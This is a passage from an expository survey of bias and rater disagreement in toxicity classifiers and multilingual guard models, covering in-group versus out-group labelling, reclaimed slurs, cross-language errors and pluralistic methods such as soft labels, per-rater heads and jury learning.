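Despite those gains, one bias hardly changed. Borkan and colleagues also define an "average equality gap", which compares the scores of harmless sentences about a group with those of other harmless sentences. It is 0 if the sentences about the group score higher half the time, and 0.5 if they always do. For "gay" it fell only from 0.48 to 0.47. Harmless sentences containing the word still outscored other harmless sentences about 97% of the time, although they no longer outscored as many toxic ones. A site with one well-chosen threshold might therefore see few extra errors, but a moderator who reads comments in order of score would still see harmless comments about gay people too early.

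The repair worked less well on real comments. It helped most with short comments, because Jigsaw had concentrated the extra text there. Even among short comments, it did not help with those about Black or Asian people, and Jigsaw had added no harmless text about either group.

All these subgroups consist of comments that mention a group, regardless of who wrote them. To learn how a classifier treats Black commenters, a website would have to sort comments by author or dialect, but it rarely has that information.

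### A fairness measure inherits its gold label

Each of these measures depends on accurate labels of which comments are toxic. Borkan and colleagues say they assume reliable labels, and they tried to meet that assumption by using artificial sentences whose toxicity is obvious and having many raters label each real comment. Adding raters reduces random error, but it does not help if most of them misread a dialect in the same way.

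In a hypothetical set of 100 posts written in a dialect, raters who do not speak it call 30 toxic. In-group raters call only 10 of those 30 toxic, and none of the other 70. A classifier flags 28 of the 30, including all 10 that the in-group raters called toxic.

| Gold label from | Non-toxic posts | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate | Toxic posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 70 | 0 | 0% | 2 of 30 |
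| In-group raters | 90 | 18 | 20% | 0 of 10 |

Suppose the classifier also flags 5% of harmless posts in standard English, where everyone agrees on the labels. Two auditors can then do the arithmetic correctly and reach opposite conclusions. One who uses the outsiders' labels will conclude that the classifier treats the dialect's speakers better than other people, while one who uses the in-group labels will find that it wrongly flags them four times as often.

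Measures that need no threshold have the same weakness. Treating the flags as scores and counting ties as half gives a subgroup AUC of 0.97 with the outsiders' labels and 0.90 with the in-group's, and either figure would look acceptable in a report.

The choice of labels also affects which fixes look successful. A second classifier might flag only the 10 posts that the in-group raters consider toxic. It makes no errors by their labels, but an auditor using the outsiders' labels would find that it misses 20 of 30 toxic posts, and might reject it for leaving the community unprotected.

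The example does not show that the in-group raters are right. If the 20 disputed posts are jokes that outsiders misunderstood, the outsiders' labels are mistakes. But if the posts insult a third group, the dialect's speakers have no special claim to judge them. Researchers in this field use "in-group" for both the author's community and the target's community, and the two may disagree.

### In-group and out-group raters in ModelCitizens

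Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, measured how far in-group and out-group raters differ on posts about a particular group. They recruited 828 people in the United States and collected 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups. Three in-group and three out-group raters judged whether each post would be toxic to the group it targeted, using a scale from 1 to 5 on which a score above 3 counted as toxic. Out-group raters therefore had to predict other people's reactions.

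The in-group and out-group labels differed on 27.5% of the posts. Some of that is due to chance, as with the small panels in D3CODE. If 30% of all people would call a post toxic, two panels of three people would reach opposite majority verdicts about 34% of the time. The direction of the differences is better evidence that the groups really disagree, since chance alone would not push the out-group's answers consistently one way.

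The table shows that direction and the percentage of posts on which four classifiers matched the in-group label. LlamaCitizen is a Llama model that Suvarna and colleagues retrained on their own in-group labels.

| Group | Out-group raters, compared with in-group | Perspective | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI o4-mini | LlamaCitizen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | Saw less harm | 63 | 68 | 70 | 78 |
| Black | Saw more harm | 51 | 63 | 75 | 72 |
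| Jewish | Saw more harm | 52 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Latino | Differed both ways | 63 | 60 | 59 | 68 |
| LGBTQ+ | Saw more harm | 56 | 65 | 62 | 71 |
| Mexican | Differed both ways | 56 | 69 | 72 | 79 |
| Muslim | Differed both ways | 57 | 73 | 73 | 75 |
| Women | Saw more harm | 69 | 77 | 74 | 85 |
| All posts | Saw more harm | 59 | 69 | 70 | 75 |

So replacing out-group raters with in-group raters would make a classifier flag fewer posts about women and gay people, but more posts about Asian people. Raising the flagging threshold for everyone in response to complaints of over-flagging would make matters worse for the Asian raters, who already thought outsiders missed harm.

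Perspective's average of 59% is very low. About 40% of the posts in the dataset were toxic, so a program that never flagged anything would score roughly 60%. The figures for single groups are less certain because the test set has 669 posts, or about 84 per group, which gives each percentage a margin of error of around ten points.

Suvarna and colleagues conclude that in-group labels should be the gold standard, noting that a model trained on them did best. Their comparison only weakly supports this. Before retraining, the Llama model matched 64.3% of the in-group labels. Training on out-group labels raised that to 72.3%, training on a majority vote of both groups to 74.9%, and training on in-group labels to 75.2%. The difference between majority-vote and in-group training is two posts out of 669. Most of the improvement came from training on this kind of post, regardless of who labelled it.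 Suvarna and colleagues also graded all the models against in-group labels, which favours the one trained on them.

Conversational context also changed the ratings. Suvarna and colleagues had GPT-4o write a comment before and after many of the posts. With these comments added, in-group and out-group raters agreed more about posts on Asian and Black people, but less about posts on the other six groups. Context therefore increased disagreement for most groups, although it is often proposed as a way to reduce it. The posts were also machine-written, and people may respond differently to real conversations.

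### Disagreement within communities about reclaimed slurs

Even when all the raters belong to the group a slur targets, merging their judgements into one label can hide differences between them. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (April 2026) examined this problem in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*. They selected 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs, which they call the n-word, the f-word and the b-word. Twenty-one Black, LGBTQIA+ and women raters judged posts containing a slur that their own community has reclaimed. The raters said whether each use was derogatory, whom it was aimed at, and whether a moderation system should report it as hate speech, first assuming that the author belonged to the group and then assuming that the author did not.

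The raters agreed very little. Chance and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would produce. Alpha was between 0.17 and 0.20 for the three slurs when raters judged whether to report a post by an in-group author, and it did not exceed 0.33 on any question. The raters were almost never unanimous on whether a slur expressed pride or camaraderie.

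For n-word posts by an outsider, alpha was −0.06, but most raters may still have agreed that such posts should be reported. Correcting for chance can make near-unanimous raters look divided, as it did in DICES.

Interviews with seven of the raters help explain the remaining disagreements. One trans participant did not think the f-word was theirs to reclaim, because they associated reclaiming it with cisgender gay men. Others had grown up in countries where a different word was the hurtful one. Some disagreements arose because a tweet was ambiguous. Two raters gave opposite answers about a tweet mentioning a "lemonade moment", because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense.

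Chance and colleagues also compared Perspective's identity attack score with the share of raters who would report each post. The table shows the average distance between the two.

| Slur | If the author is in-group | If the author is an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Perspective gave every n-word post at least 0.40, including one that paraphrased lyrics by the rapper Noname. Its scores were close to the raters' views only when the raters imagined that an outsider had written the post (a distance of 0.14, compared with 0.42 otherwise). These distances are a rough guide, because a Perspective score is not a reliable estimate of the share of people who object. But Perspective gives a post the same score whoever wrote it, so the share of raters who would report an n-word post must have changed by at least 28 percentage points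 on average when they imagined a different author.

A score that doesn't depend on who the author is cannot match the raters' answers in both cases. For the n-word, its average distance from the raters across the two cases will be at least 0.14, however good the model is. A classifier could do better if it had information about the author's identity, but Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities for this purpose because it would support surveillance.

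The study is small, and Chance and colleagues do not present it as representative. They recruited through organisations for Black, queer and women AI researchers, and they chose posts that another classifier, Detoxify, had rated as either very toxic or not toxic. A different sample might show more agreement. Still, 21 people with similar jobs and a shared identity could not produce a stable gold label, which is a reason to doubt that the majority view of a few in-group raters represents their community. The same doubt applies to methods such as jury learning, which let a website's operators choose the mix of raters whose judgement they want.

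### The same insult in two languages

Some errors are obvious without consulting a community. Ghosh, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, gave Perspective the English sentence "let it go" with an obscene insult in front. It scored 0.97 with the English insult, but 0.10 with the equivalent Hindi word, spelled in Latin letters as Indians often write it online.

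Perspective scored "You are a Tamilian!" too high, at 0.74, compared with 0.17 for "You are a Californian!" It scored a complaint about "presstitutes", an Indian slur for journalists, too low, at 0.18. That score rose to 0.71 when Ghosh and colleagues spelled out the pun as "prostitutes in the press".

They searched systematically for such cases in 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines, looking for words that were unusually common in one country's high-scoring tweets. They then put each word into 33 template sentences, such as "I really dislike *person*", and recorded how much it changed the score. Ordinary insults gave every sentence a high score. Words such as "muslim" and "feminist" mainly raised the scores of sentences in the middle of the range, and some local slurs had almost no effect.

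Finally, they asked 25 people in each country how offensive the words were. Indian raters found the identity words no more offensive than the words that had barely moved Perspective's scores, and they did find slurs like "presstitutes" offensive, which confirms both kinds of error by local standards. Nigerian raters fitted the pattern less well, rating a set of words including "feminist", "africans" and "maggot" slightly more offensive than the researchers had expected. With about five ratings per word, this difference may be noise, but researchers abroad can also misjudge what counts as an error.

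A classifier can also be biased against a language. *Toxic Bias* (2023) found that Perspective rated German as more toxic than other languages, and it lists published studies that this could affect. One of them concluded that QAnon conspiracy messages on Telegram were more toxic in German and Portuguese than in English. Some or all of that difference may have come from the scoring. Hartmann and colleagues add that outsiders cannot trace the cause of such biases, because Jigsaw documented too little of its rating process.

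### Guard models in eleven languages

Most of these results describe Perspective as it was several years ago. Sabadin and colleagues tested newer systems in 2026, using HateCheck and its versions in ten other languages, which native speakers wrote or checked. They ran a word list, an open toxicity classifier and three guard models: the small and large versions of Qwen3Guard, which covers 119 languages, and PolyGuard, which covers 17.

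The harmless test sentences resemble hate without being hateful. Some, for example, quote a hateful remark to condemn it. The hateful sentences contain no slurs or swear words. The table shows the percentage of harmless sentences that the two larger guard models flagged and the percentage of hateful ones they missed. The last two columns compare PolyGuard's AUC with the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers, which is the average of their accuracy on harmless and hateful sentences. The two figures are comparable because AUC equals balanced accuracy when answers are yes or no.

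| Language | Qwen3Guard (large): flagged / missed | PolyGuard: flagged / missed | PolyGuard's AUC | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26 / 9 | 61 / 1 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| German | 31 / 16 | 65 / 6 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| French | 30 / 12 | 63 / 5 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 29 / 63 | 69 / 16 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20 / 77 | 57 / 40 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than native speakers. The gain from larger models varied by language. In nine of the languages, the average AUC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the large one. In Arabic and Hindi it stayed between 0.54 and 0.59, close to chance, although PolyGuard's training data included both languages.

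The Hindi figures show how a fairness report can mislead even with good labels. All three guard models flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language. A company that published only false positive rates could present Hindi speakers as the best-treated group, even though the models missed between 40% and 77% of the hate in Hindi. The word list had no false positives in Hindi because its Hindi entries were in the Devanagari script and matched nothing.

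The toxicity classifier typically gave a harmless sentence a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. A website that applied the same threshold to both languages would unintentionally be lenient towards French speakers and harsh towards Portuguese speakers.

Sabadin and colleagues also say that PolyGuard fails Arabic speakers by flagging more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language, and by missing more hate than in any other language except Hindi. The claim about missed hate is well supported, but their own statistics undercut the claim about harmless sentences. Across many languages, some gap always appears by chance. If ten languages have the same true error rate of 10% and 100 test sentences each, the best and worst will still differ by about nine points on average. PolyGuard's false positive rates differed by 12.3 points between the best and worst languages, and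 chance alone would have produced a gap of about 12.6. The gap in missed hate was 39.3 points, three times what chance would produce.

The findings also call for caution because all three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour, so they have a commercial interest in showing that existing systems rely too much on wording. Guard models are built to check requests to chatbots, but the test sentences resemble social media posts. The sentences also differ from language to language, so some of the gaps may reflect how people wrote them.

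The French results illustrate the gold-label problem. Native speakers labelled 55% of the officially harmless French sentences as hateful, which is why their balanced accuracy is only 0.70. PolyGuard flagged 63% of those sentences. These are mistakes according to the official labels, but many French speakers would have made the same ones, and the test may be partly at fault.

### Poor coverage or a different norm

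A classifier covers a language poorly when it misses meanings that fluent speakers grasp easily. The Hindi insult is a clear case, since nobody supposes that Indians find it milder than English speakers find a comparable English insult. A difference in norms remains even when everyone understands the text. If a classifier covers group B's language poorly, better training data might enable it to recognise the satirical remark in the invented example as mockery. It would still have to give one answer for a remark that 70% of group B and 20% of group A consider toxic.

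Researchers can separate poor language coverage from disagreement among readers by holding one of them constant. In D3CODE everyone read the same English comments, so the differences between countries cannot come from a classifier's language skills. HateCheck does roughly the reverse by testing comparable kinds of hate in many languages. If native speakers agree on a sentence and the classifier gets it wrong, as with most of the Arabic and Hindi sentences, poor coverage is the more likely explanation. More data in a language will not resolve disagreement among its native speakers, such as that found in French.

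Machine-translating training data extends a classifier to more languages, but it can also import norms from the source language. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), PolyGuard's developers obtained training data for 17 languages by machine-translating WildGuard's data. Each translated example keeps its original label, so the model learns to classify an Arabic insult using a judgement that a person or another model made about an English sentence. Local insults with no English equivalent never enter the data. Translation errors seem to be a smaller problem, at least for chatbots. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder particular prompts were to refuse safely in other languages.

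In *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested knowledge of norms more directly, using chatbots instead of classifiers. They wrote 100 requests for each of ten countries, and every request contained a detail that would offend people there or could break the law. In one, a user in Türkiye asks for help with a larger task and mentions in passing that they plan to throw away bread, which is disrespectful there. A model passed if its reply recognized the problem.

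Ten leading models detected 69.5% of the problems in the American requests, 38.5% in the Turkish ones and 37.7% in the Indian ones. Missing knowledge of the norms explains only part of these failures. When Choi and colleagues stated the problem in a short, direct query, the models' average across all countries rose from 49.9% to 83.2%. The models could often identify the custom when asked directly but failed to apply it when the request was mainly about something else.

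Language explains another part of the failures. For countries with non-European languages, the models detected more of the problems when the same requests were in English. If the models had only lacked knowledge of the customs, switching to English would not have helped. For countries with European languages, they detected fewer problems in English. Because the study pairs each country with one language, the effects of language and missing cultural knowledge cannot be fully separated. Training on a local language did not guarantee that a model would detect the problems. Most of the 27 models built for particular countries detected fewer than 15% of them, and several detected none.

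Some developers now write training data for a region instead of translating it. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a guard model trained on culturally adapted prompts in ten languages of the Indian subcontinent, including Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. The model flagged none of the safe but dangerous-sounding requests in XSTest, so better coverage need not mean more false alarms. But XSTest does not cover reclaimed slurs or religious satire, and the model still labels every prompt either safe or unsafe, even when people in the region disagree about it.

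## How can a classifier keep several judgements instead of one?

A classifier that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" cannot show that people disagree. Developers usually discard the disagreement before training, when they merge the raters' answers into a gold label. Pluralistic methods postpone the merging or skip it. The simplest keep only the number of raters who objected, while the most ambitious keep enough information about each rater to predict what that person would say about a comment they have never read.

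### What majority vote discards

In the invented example, 20% of group A and 70% of group B call the satirical remark toxic. If group A supplies a share *a* of the raters, the share of all raters who call it toxic is

$$t = 0.20\,a + 0.70\,(1-a) = 0.70 - 0.50\,a.$$

When 60% of the raters are from group A, *t* is 40% and the gold label is "not toxic". When 20% are from group A, *t* is 60% and the label is "toxic". The label flips when group A falls below 40% of the pool. The developers may not know they made a choice, because they often don't record which groups their raters belong to.

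Those figures assume a large panel. If only three raters judge each comment, a pool with 60% from group A will still produce the label "toxic" about 35% of the time, so two almost identical remarks can receive opposite labels. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that this makes the training data inconsistent. Some raters label a sentence hate speech because of a certain phrase, while different raters decide that another sentence with the same phrase isn't hate speech. The merged labels then contradict each other, even though each rater may have been consistent.

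*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, the June 2026 study of the HateXplain dataset, examined which labels the annotators disagreed about. Three crowd workers had labelled each of 20,148 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on almost half of the training posts. Of the 950 test posts they disagreed on, 405 (42.6%) received only "hate speech" and "offensive" labels. Everyone who rated those posts objected to them, but not equally strongly. On a platform that removes hate speech but allows offensive posts, a single vote would decide whether such a post stays up.

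The paper interprets this as a sign that raters draw the line between offence and hatred in different places, which is plausible, but the numbers are weaker evidence for it than they seem. More than half of the disputed posts had at least one "normal" vote, so those disputes were not only about the line between offence and hatred. Raters disagreed most about posts with the majority label "offensive" (68%, compared with 51% for hate speech and 36% for normal posts). Random error could also produce this pattern, because "offensive" lies between the other two labels and a careless rater can miss it in either direction.

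The words that raters highlighted as evidence are more informative. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between two raters' highlights averaged 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels on these posts and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one. If the disagreements came from misreading, the highlights of pairs who disagreed should overlap less. But someone can highlight the right words and then click the wrong label. The paper acknowledges that three raters per post are too few to separate a difference in values from noise. Three people with identical views who each make a mistake 10% of the time will disagree on 27% of posts.

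### Soft labels

The smallest change is to train the classifier on soft labels, so it learns to predict the share of raters who object. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that soft labels are the natural target, because a classifier already produces a probability for every answer. Reducing the raters' answers to a single label discards information the classifier could have represented.

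In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) used soft labels to train classifiers to detect sexism in YouTube comments. Three native speakers of the relevant dialect judged each of 6,731 comments in Saudi, Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic, and they disagreed on 34%. When two of the three called a comment sexist, the training target was 0.67. A yes-or-no prediction for that comment differs from that target by at least 0.33. In this study, soft labels brought predictions closer to the raters' judgements on contested comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones.

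A soft label still depends on who the raters are. The satirical remark gets 0.40 when 60% of the raters come from group A and 0.60 when 20% do. The score changes gradually instead of flipping, but a website with a threshold of 0.5 still reaches the same two verdicts as before. The score also doesn't show which group objected.

A developer who knows the raters' groups could calculate a separate soft label for each group. The formula above would then give the result for any mix of the two groups without new ratings. But this requires enough raters from every group for every comment, and the three per region in D3CODE are far too few. The other methods address this shortage by predicting the missing ratings.

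### One output per rater

Ratings can be arranged in a table with a row for each text and a column for each rater. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues worked mainly with the Gab Hate Corpus, in which 18 people rated 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Most posts had only about three ratings, so 83% of the cells were blank. The researchers compared three ways of filling in the blank cells.

The most direct way is to train 18 separate models, one on each person's ratings. This took 158 minutes, compared with about 20 for an ordinary classifier, and worked worst, because each model could learn only from the posts its rater had seen. A single model whose last layer has 18 outputs, one for each rater, needs less computation.

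The third design, called multi-task, did best and took 22 minutes to train. A shared language model converts each post into a list of 768 numbers that represents its content. Each rater has a separate small layer, called a head, that uses those numbers to predict that person's answer. Each rating adjusts both the shared model and the head of the person who gave it, so every head benefits from everyone's ratings.

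For a new post, all 18 heads give an answer. A website can still take the majority of the predicted answers if it needs a single verdict, and in this experiment that verdict matched the human majority slightly better than an ordinary classifier did (an F1 score of 0.59 against 0.57). It can also measure how far the predictions differ. If a share *q* of the heads predicts "hateful", their variance is

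$$\sigma^2 = q\,(1-q),$$

which is 0 when they are unanimous and 0.25 when they are evenly divided. The variance averaged 0.05 when the model's verdict matched the human majority and 0.17 when it did not. A website could therefore use it to choose which posts to send to a human moderator.

This design needs many ratings from each person. The Gab raters had judged about 4,800 posts each. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also tried a dataset about emotions with 82 raters, some of whom had given fewer than 100 ratings. There the multi-task model did worse than the ordinary classifier on four of six emotions, and some of its heads had no example of the emotion they were supposed to detect. Crowdsourced toxicity data usually has even fewer ratings per person. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, worked with two datasets that had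 thousands of raters and about 20 ratings from each rater.

As a compromise, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) proposes grouping raters who tend to agree and giving each group one output. Each output is then trained on more data, but a person who disagrees with the rest of their group is still outvoted.

### Testing the methods on HateXplain

The HateXplain study trained three versions of the same language model: one with majority labels, one with soft labels, and one with a separate head for each of the 106 raters who had judged at least 50 training posts. It averaged the predictions of all the heads to get one answer from the third version.

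| | Majority labels | Soft labels | One head per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the gold label when raters were unanimous | 80% | 80% | 83% |
| Matched the gold label when raters disagreed | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers on posts split between "hate speech" and "offensive" | 71% | 65% | 50% |

The model trained on majority labels was confidently wrong on the posts that divided people. This is unsurprising, since a two-to-one vote and a unanimous one produce identical training examples. The other two methods made the model less confident but no more accurate. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* concludes that changing the training method cannot solve the problem and that developers must change how they collect ratings, for instance by using a graduated scale of harm.

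The experiment does not support so strong a conclusion. It scored all three models against the majority label, which the paper itself criticises for excluding minority judgements. A model that correctly predicted every dissenting rater would not score any higher for doing so. Averaging 106 heads also merges the judgements again, as the paper concedes, and the study did not report how well each head predicted its own rater. The drop in confidence is more relevant, because a classifier should be less certain about posts that divide people, but averaging any heads that disagree would produce some of that drop.

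### Rater and group embeddings

Twenty ratings from one person are too few to train a separate head for them, but a model can also use ratings from people who answered similarly. It represents each rater by a short list of numbers, called an embedding. Training adjusts these numbers to help predict the ratings, and raters who react alike tend to end up with similar embeddings. A single shared network then predicts a person's answer from their embedding and the text's. Streaming services predict customers' film ratings in much the same way.

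*Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (2025) describes one such design, called AART. Its training formula penalises wrong predictions and very large numbers in the rater embeddings. The second penalty discourages the model from memorising individual answers. A further term pulls the embeddings of like-minded raters together.

Models can also learn embeddings for groups. Zhang and Çöltekin convert a rater's combination of eight traits, including age, education, politics and gender, into one list of numbers. When two people have rated the same comment, training moves their lists closer together if they agreed and further apart if they did not. In their tests, this method predicted individual ratings better than using one head per rater.

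Their result conflicts with an earlier one by Orlikowski and colleagues, who gave each demographic group its own layer and found that real groups helped no more than randomly shuffled ones. Zhang and Çöltekin suggest that a single trait, such as gender, contains too little information and that combinations contain more. Another possible explanation is that the model was partly recognising individuals rather than learning about groups. Few people share all eight traits, so a full combination may almost identify a particular person, and nearly all the hate speech raters in the test data had also supplied training data.

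### How jury learning predicts each juror

Embeddings let a classifier predict how thousands of people would judge a new comment, but a website still has to decide whose judgements to use. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes that decision explicit by having the website's staff specify a jury, for example six women and six men with a given mix of political views. The system then predicts how such a jury would judge the comment. Gordon had also led the work on the disagreement deconvolution, which showed that no single answer can satisfy all the raters.

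The training data consists of 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280. The ratings run from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Raters also reported their gender, race, age, education and political affiliation, whether they were parents, and whether religion was important to them. Because each comment has only five ratings, a table of every comment against every rater is 99.97% empty.

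For rater *i* and comment *j*, the model predicts

$$\hat{y}_{ij} = f(x_j,\; r_i,\; g_i).$$

Here $x_j$ is the embedding of the comment, produced by a language model trained on tweets. $r_i$ is the rater's own embedding, and $g_i$ represents the embeddings of the rater's groups. The group embeddings let the model use the ratings of everyone in the group, while the rater's own embedding represents how the rater differs from the other members.

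The function *f* is a neural network that engineers developed to recommend products. One part multiplies entries from the different lists, so it can learn that a certain kind of rater reacts strongly to a certain kind of comment. Another part has ordinary layers that can pick up less regular patterns. A film service can usually rely on what other customers thought of a film, but nobody has rated a new comment yet, so jury learning depends heavily on the comment's embedding. Gordon and colleagues therefore trained the language model together with the rest of the system.

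### From predicted jurors to a verdict

The staff fill twelve seats by stating the traits that each juror should have. The system randomly picks a rater from the dataset for each seat, predicts the twelve ratings and averages them. It repeats this with 100 different juries of the same composition and takes the median of the averages:

$$V(x) = \operatorname*{median}_{k=1,\ldots,100}\left(\frac{1}{12}\sum_{i \in J_k} \hat{y}_i(x)\right),$$

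where $J_k$ is the *k*-th jury. A comment with a verdict of 1 or more counts as toxic. Because the system uses the median, a few unusual juries or badly predicted jurors have little effect. It offers much less protection against an error that affects most of the jurors in the same way.

The system averages these ratings to reach a verdict, so strong feelings carry more weight than they would in a majority vote. If three jurors rate a comment 4 and the other nine rate it 0, the average is exactly 1 and the comment counts as toxic. For data with yes-or-no answers, the system uses majority votes instead.

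Suppose a jury with six seats for group A and six for group B gives a yes-or-no verdict on the satirical remark. If the model predicts everyone correctly, an average of 5.4 of the 12 jurors will call it toxic. About 53% of the sampled juries will have a majority for "not toxic", 23% will have a majority for "toxic", and the rest will tie. The system will answer "not toxic" and report how often other juries of the same composition decided differently. A moderator can then see that the verdict could easily have been different, and can look up which jurors objected.

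The system can also search for a counterfactual jury, which is the smallest change in composition that would reverse the verdict. If $p_k$ is the number of seats that group *k* has now and $p^*_k$ the number it would have afterwards, the system minimises

$$\sum_k (p_k - p^*_k)^2$$

while keeping twelve jurors and requiring the opposite verdict. For the satirical remark, the answer is to move two seats from group A to group B. With four jurors from A and eight from B, an average of 6.4 would call the remark toxic. With only one seat moved, the average would be 5.9, just short of half. For a death threat there may be no composition that changes the result, which would show that the comment isn't contested among these groups.

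The composition can vary from comment to comment. Staff could fix six seats and fill the rest according to the topic, for example by having more women judge comments about women's issues. The software leaves its users to decide who deserves those seats, which is a political question.

### Why the jurors are individuals

Gordon and colleagues simulated individual jurors rather than one representative for each group, because using representatives invites the ecological fallacy, which is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members. A representative of group B would always call the satirical remark toxic. On a jury with five members from A and seven from B, the representatives would vote seven to five for "toxic", while individual jurors would cast an average of only 5.9 of the 12 votes for it.

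Individuals' ratings were also easier to predict when the model had information about the raters. A classifier with no such information had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 0.90 points. A version of the model given only the raters' groups had an error of 0.81, and a version that could also identify each rater, and so use their past ratings, had an error of 0.61. Group information therefore helped a little and past ratings helped much more, which fits the D3CODE finding that individuals differ far more than countries do.

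### What Gordon and colleagues found

They compared jury learning with an ordinary classifier built on the same language model. The table shows each system's MAE on the five-point scale.

| What the system had to predict | Ordinary classifier | Jury learning |
|---|---|---|
| Individual ratings by anyone in the test data | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Individual ratings by jurors whom moderators had asked for | 1.05 | 0.62 |
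| The average rating from ten people who judged the same comment | 0.41 | 0.27 |

The ordinary classifier's mean absolute error on individual ratings was 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62. An error of 0.6 is still large when a rating of 1 is enough for a comment to count as toxic.

The improvement in predicting averages is more surprising, because an ordinary classifier already learns to predict averages. The jury model did better because it was given the identities of the ten people who rated each comment, and an average of so few ratings depends strongly on who the raters are. A website that wants to know what the general public thinks has no such list and should expect a smaller gain.

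Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 content moderators, nearly all from Discord, to read some sample comments and design a jury for an imaginary platform. In the 16 juries they could analyse, the share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times that in the original rater pool, which was 74% white, and the share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times as large. Most moderators said they wanted a diverse or fair jury, and most gave extra seats to groups attacked in the sample comments.

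On average, these juries changed 14% of the ordinary classifier's decisions. As one would hope, the comments whose outcome changed were more contested. Two randomly chosen raters disagreed about them 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the other comments.

Part of the 14% probably comes from differences in the two systems' design rather than from who sat on the juries. Isolating the effect of composition would require comparing the moderators' juries with simulated juries that matched the original rater pool. The study also did not test whether the people affected would consider the new decisions better. It does show that moderators, when asked, choose a very different panel from the one a typical dataset gives them.

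*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes a later system that predicts toxicity ratings about as well and takes half as long to train.

### Simulated jurors never deliberate

The main weakness of jury learning is that the jurors never deliberate. Each juror is a prediction based on a person's traits and, for most raters, about 20 earlier ratings. Gordon and colleagues say they borrowed the voting panel from the courts but not its deliberation.

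This matters most when raters have misunderstood something. Suppose only 20% of group B would still object to the satirical remark after someone explained the joke. A real jury with six members from each group might start with five or six objections and finish with two or three. The simulated jury would stay at five or six, because the people it imitates rated comments alone and without explanation. Discussion can also push a group towards an extreme, but it gives people a chance to correct mistakes and hear reasons.

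Models may also be worst at predicting the people whom a website adds to represent a minority view. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms for predicting individual ratings on 46 English datasets. The algorithms included multi-task models and several recommender systems, but not jury learning. The more often a person disagreed with other raters, the less accurately the algorithms predicted that person's ratings. On a scale from 0 to 4, the mean squared error was about 0.4 higher for people who disagreed one standard deviation more than average.

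Some of those contrarians may have been careless, and nobody can predict random answers. The study relied on the datasets' creators to have removed such people. It found no significant evidence that the algorithms did worse on people who had given fewer ratings. That is mildly reassuring for datasets with little data per person, but the study compared raters within the same dataset, so it does not show that 20 ratings per person are as good as 4,800.

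### Prompting a language model with past ratings

General-purpose language models can imitate a rater without special training. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, describe a simple procedure that came second in a competition on learning from disagreement. They gave a model ten texts that a person had already rated, with the ratings, and prompted it to predict how the same person would rate a new text. After repeating this for every rater, they combined the predictions into a soft label.

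They tried two ways of choosing the ten examples. One picks texts that resemble the new one but not each other. If *q* is the new text and *S* the set of examples chosen so far, the next example is the text *x* with the highest value of

$$0.7\,\text{sim}(q, x) - 0.3\,\max_{x' \in S}\text{sim}(x, x'),$$

where sim measures the similarity of two texts. The other method ignores the content and picks examples that reflect how often the person gives each rating. Neither was clearly better. Similar examples worked best for yes-or-no judgements of irony, while the second method often produced more accurate soft labels elsewhere.

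The 2024 models copied individual raters' habits well. In a test about paraphrases, one rater gave a score of 0 much more often than the others, and so did the models when imitating that rater. But the models often predicted that everyone would agree about a text that looked simple. For example, one user replied "How old are you?" to a post about the days when Indian coins were made of silver. Most raters took the reply as ironic, although nothing in its wording signals irony. None of the tasks was about toxicity, but satire could cause the same kind of error there.

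Bazaid and Zubiaga used prompts to get three kinds of judgement from GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 model from OpenAI. They asked whether a comment was sexist, how many of three Arabic-speaking raters would call it sexist, and how one particular rater would answer, given eight of that person's ratings. These prompts correspond to a gold label, a soft label and a head for one rater, and switching between them takes no retraining. However, they found that neither soft labels nor per-rater predictions reliably identified which comments were contested.

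### Value profiles

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) represent each rater with a short description in plain English, because a list of past ratings is hard for a person to interpret and an embedding is impossible. One language model reads a rater's past ratings and writes a profile of the values that might explain them, such as a high tolerance for offensive language. A second model reads the profile and a new text, and gives a probability for each possible answer. They trained only the second model, so that the profiles would stay readable and not turn into a code that only the models could interpret.

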